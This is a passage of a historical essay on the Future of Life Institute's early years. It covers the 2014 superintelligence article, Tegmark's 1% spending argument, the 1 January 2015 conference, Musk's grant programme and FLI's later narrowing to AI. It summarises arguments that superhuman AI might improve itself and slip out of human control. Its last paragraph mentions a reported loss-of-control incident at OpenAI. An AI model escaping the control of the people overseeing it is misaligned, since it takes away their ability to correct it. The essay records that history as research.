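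Both announcements put Tallinn first and neither mentioned Tegmark, who was leading the institute. Tallinn was the founder their readers were most likely to know. FHI also listed Church, Alda and Wilczek with Tallinn as "board members", although those three were only advisers. Of the six people in the discussion, counting Alda, only Wu and McAfee therefore had no existing formal connection with the institute.

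## How artificial intelligence became the main concern

In May 2014, the people involved in FLI were talking about AI more than its official wording suggests. FLI's first mission statement did not mention AI, and the launch panel had as many speakers on biology as on AI. Judged by these facts alone, AI appears to have been only one of several concerns.

Wilczek told the launch audience that malignant AI had been "a main focus of our discussions within the FLI". He worked at MIT, so he could easily have attended the brainstorming meetings, and all five founders were present when he spoke. His remark is the most direct evidence from the time of what FLI discussed in private, although military AI was his assigned subject, which gave him a reason to bring it up, and "a main focus" doesn't rule out others.

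Krakovna's announcement a few weeks later supports him, since it included the plan for AI researchers to develop safety guidelines. She mentioned no such plan for biologists, although Church was an adviser. FLI's first project, a newspaper article published before the launch, was also about AI.

### The article of April 2014

In a Huffington Post article on 19 April, five weeks before FLI's launch, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss superhuman machines as science fiction. The Independent published a slightly different version on 1 May, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. *Transcendence* was a new film about such a machine, with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman, who later became an adviser to FLI.

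They began with recent progress, such as self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and expected far more in the coming decades. They argued that because human intelligence has produced everything civilisation offers, machines that add to it might help end war, disease and poverty. They also warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

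They then sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Autonomous weapons came first, followed by economic disruption, for which they cited McAfee and Brynjolfsson's book. Three of the five launch talks were about AI, if McAfee's subject counts as AI, as it did in the article.

The long-term danger was superintelligence. The argument was that a human brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and that no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing more advanced ones. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then keep improving their own design, as Good had suggested in 1965.

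The first step is fairly strong if thinking is a kind of computation, but it shows only that such machines are possible, not that anyone will build them. The second step depends on how hard each improvement is. If the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability, progress will slow down. The four men claimed only that an explosive transition was possible, which is about as much as their argument supports. They added that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

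Finally, they complained that people were neglecting the risks of AI. If aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that was more or less how people were treating AI. The article named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI as exceptions where serious research was going on. The Huffington Post version, which Wei quoted three days later in *We should take Skynet seriously*, called the four institutes "small". Including FLI was generous, since it was about three months old and had no researchers.

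The Independent's notes on the writers listed their professorships and prizes but did not mention that Tegmark ran FLI or that the other three advised it. An ordinary reader could not have known that the four were recommending organisations they belonged to. When CSER drew attention to the article, it did describe Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisers.

### Tegmark's one per cent

Tegmark had made much of this case before FLI existed, in an essay called "Humanity in jeopardy" and in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2013, so his worry about AI did not come from the new institute. The Edge answer and the 2014 article have almost the same sentence about particles and almost the same list of things a superhuman machine might do, from outsmarting financial markets to manipulating leaders. Tegmark therefore probably drafted a good part of the article, though newspapers put Hawking's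 name in the headline.

In a passage that did not make it into the article, Tegmark wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of a "singularity" within our lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used that word for an intelligence explosion, after which he thought nobody could make reliable predictions.

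The second percentage does not follow from the first just because the two match. Whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on how likely a singularity is to go badly, how much the research would help and how much is at stake. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity, half of all singularities would be disastrous, and the research would prevent one in ten of the disasters. The research then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster. Spending 1% of GDP every year for fifty years costs half a year's output, ignoring growth. The spending is therefore worthwhile if preventing a disaster is worth more than 1,000 years of output.

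People who care about the generations who might never be born will probably think extinction is much worse than that, while people who count only those now alive might not. The figure for how much the research would help is also a guess, and it was a particularly poor one in 2013 because hardly anyone had worked out what research to do.

The argument has two further problems. If a hundred unrelated dangers each had a 1% chance of happening, the same rule would use up the whole economy. And 1% of world output was then more than $700 billion a year, far more than the few people working on AI safety could have spent sensibly. The argument is much stronger for the first few million dollars, which might pay for finding out whether larger sums would help. FLI would soon be able to offer roughly that amount.

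### How readers took the article

Even people who already worried about AI had mixed feelings about the article. In the online rationality community, one reader thought it contained little argument and doubted it would have changed their mind. Another replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and that nobody could expect more from a few paragraphs for the general public. This seems a little harsh, since the article does contain an argument, though each step gets only a sentence or two.

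Others cared most about Russell, who had co-written a leading AI textbook. One reader, who had met him as a student, was startled to see his name and put little weight on the three physicists, who were well outside their field. Hawking's fame probably attracted more of the public, but Russell's support was better evidence that the claim was true. Another reader was sorry that Russell's co-author, Peter Norvig of Google, had not joined him. Norvig signed an FLI letter in 2015, but it was about autonomous weapons and did not commit him to any view about superintelligence.

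The Atlantic ran a piece in May, so the subject was getting some attention in the general press before FLI had held a public event.

Many AI researchers were unconvinced. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about people developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were mistaking real advances in one part of AI for progress on the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own.

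FLI did not reply to Brooks by name, but Tegmark (2015) answered several views of this kind in *Let's Get Prepared!*. He agreed that AI is not intrinsically malevolent. People don't generally hate ants either, he wrote, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam and an anthill is in the way, the ants lose. This answers the malevolence part of the objection well, and it is much the same point as Tallinn's thermostat example.

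His answer about timing is weaker. He reported that most of the AI researchers at FLI's first conference put the odds of human-level AI within our lifetime above 50%. But they had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, so they were probably more interested in the possibility than their colleagues. Still, if that many researchers disagreed with Brooks, he was not speaking for the whole field.

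Tegmark also blamed journalists for scaremongering, and complained that some had called FLI's first open letter "apocalyptic" within a day. The letter was quite mild, but nine months earlier he had put his name to an article about what might be the last event in human history, so it was not surprising that journalists remembered it.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants, including AI researchers from universities and companies as well as economists and lawyers. Tallinn paid for the whole event.

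Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* that the aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working". People who disagreed about how worried to be might still agree on research that could start straight away. This approach suited a new organisation that needed the cooperation of sceptical experts. It was also close to the plan Krakovna had described in June, though the participants produced a list of research priorities rather than the safety guidelines she had mentioned.

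Tegmark has also traced the conference to his New Year's resolution. He gave the wrong year in the interview, and Wiblin and Harris repeated it in their introduction. The story is plausible with the date corrected to 2014, but he also seems to have remembered the resolution as more about AI than it was. In 2022 he said he had been complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously, but in his book he described a worry about technology in general. Krakovna's announcement is better evidence of when FLI began planning to bring AI researchers together.

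The open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and endorsed the list of priorities. FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), reported that nearly everyone at the conference had signed it by the end. More than 8,600 people eventually signed, including Musk, Hawking and many leading AI researchers. It is hard to know what the signatures mean, because the wording was so moderate that someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could have signed just to support making self-driving cars reliable. But few AI researchers had publicly supported safety research of any kind before 2015, so even this much agreement was useful to FLI.

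Open Philanthropy, an outside grant-maker whose staff attended, thought the conference had attracted prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and seemed to have led many of them to take it more seriously. Open Philanthropy was not wholly independent, because it later funded FLI and let FLI's staff review its write-up before publication, but the same write-up criticised other parts of FLI's work.

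### Musk's money and the first grants

At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million donation for a programme of AI safety grants. FLI, which had run on a tiny budget in 2014, would now invite researchers to apply for the money. Galef (2015) told FLI's followers in *January 2015 Newsletter* that applications would open on 22 January.

About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, roughly fifteen times what FLI had available. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI planned to use $6 million of Musk's money in this first round. Open Philanthropy later added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners, who were to receive about $7 million in total.

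Of the 37 grants, 32 funded research projects and ranged from $20,000 to $342,727. Four funded conferences and education. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom at Oxford for a centre to study AI strategy.

Some projects dealt directly with superintelligence. MIRI, for example, received $250,000 for work on aligning it with human interests. Many others addressed more ordinary problems, such as predicting when a machine-learning system will fail or protecting the financial system from AI. A computer scientist could work on most of these without believing in an intelligence explosion, which probably helped FLI recruit people from outside the existing groups.

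The three largest grants went to Bostrom, Russell and Francesca Rossi, all of whom were on FLI's scientific advisory board by 2015. Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, had joined it that January. This overlap doesn't show favouritism, because FLI used 16 reviewers, Open Philanthropy helped to evaluate the proposals, and FLI had chosen its advisers from the fairly small number of people likely to write strong ones. But it gives some support to the reader who worried in 2014 that the existential-risk groups were too close to each other.

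### Wider, then narrower

In 2015 FLI spent $2.9 million, 89% of it on the AI grants. That figure exaggerates how much the founders had narrowed their interests, because Musk had given his money for AI and they could not have spent it on anything else. How they used their own time is a better sign of their priorities, and FLI's other two open letters that year were also about AI. One called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and collected more than 20,000 signatures, and the other was about AI's effect on the economy.

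Outsiders understandably concluded that the institute was mainly about artificial intelligence. Scientific American wrote that its purpose was "to consider the dark side of artificial intelligence", although the mission statement did not describe it that way.

But FLI was also trying to do more about other risks. In April 2015 it held a meeting on biotechnology with Church and other experts. In October it relaunched its website to cover biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI, and towards the end of the year it began to work on nuclear weapons. In the annual report, Tegmark called the work on nuclear weapons and biotechnology FLI's "first explorations" of those subjects. If so, FLI had done little about either in 2014, even if its mission allowed more, and AI had been its main concern in practice from the beginning.

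Open Philanthropy had doubts about the wider programme. It gave $100,000 towards FLI's plans for 2016, which included a campaign to discourage universities and cities from investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but it thought the campaign was unlikely to change policy much. It also pointed out that FLI's strength had been bringing attention and credibility to the risks of AI, and that other subjects did not necessarily need these.

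Aguirre told Filan in 2025 that AGI had been "clearly decades away" when FLI started, and that FLI had become more focused on AI in "the last few years". It still worked on nuclear weapons and biology, but focused more on where they overlapped with AI.

Aguirre's memory of the timescale mostly fits what the founders wrote at the time. The April 2014 article was about the coming decades, and nobody at FLI seems to have thought that human-level AI was close. But "clearly" is too strong, because Tegmark wrote in 2015 that nobody knew the probability of human-level AI within our lifetime. Aguirre is also right that FLI narrowed later, if he means that it gave up much of its separate work on other risks. AI was already more prominent than the other subjects in 2014.

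FLI's focus has narrowed so far that its newsletters for June, July and August 2026 all led with AI. The August issue, "The most urgent warning shot yet", covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for a way to slow down.
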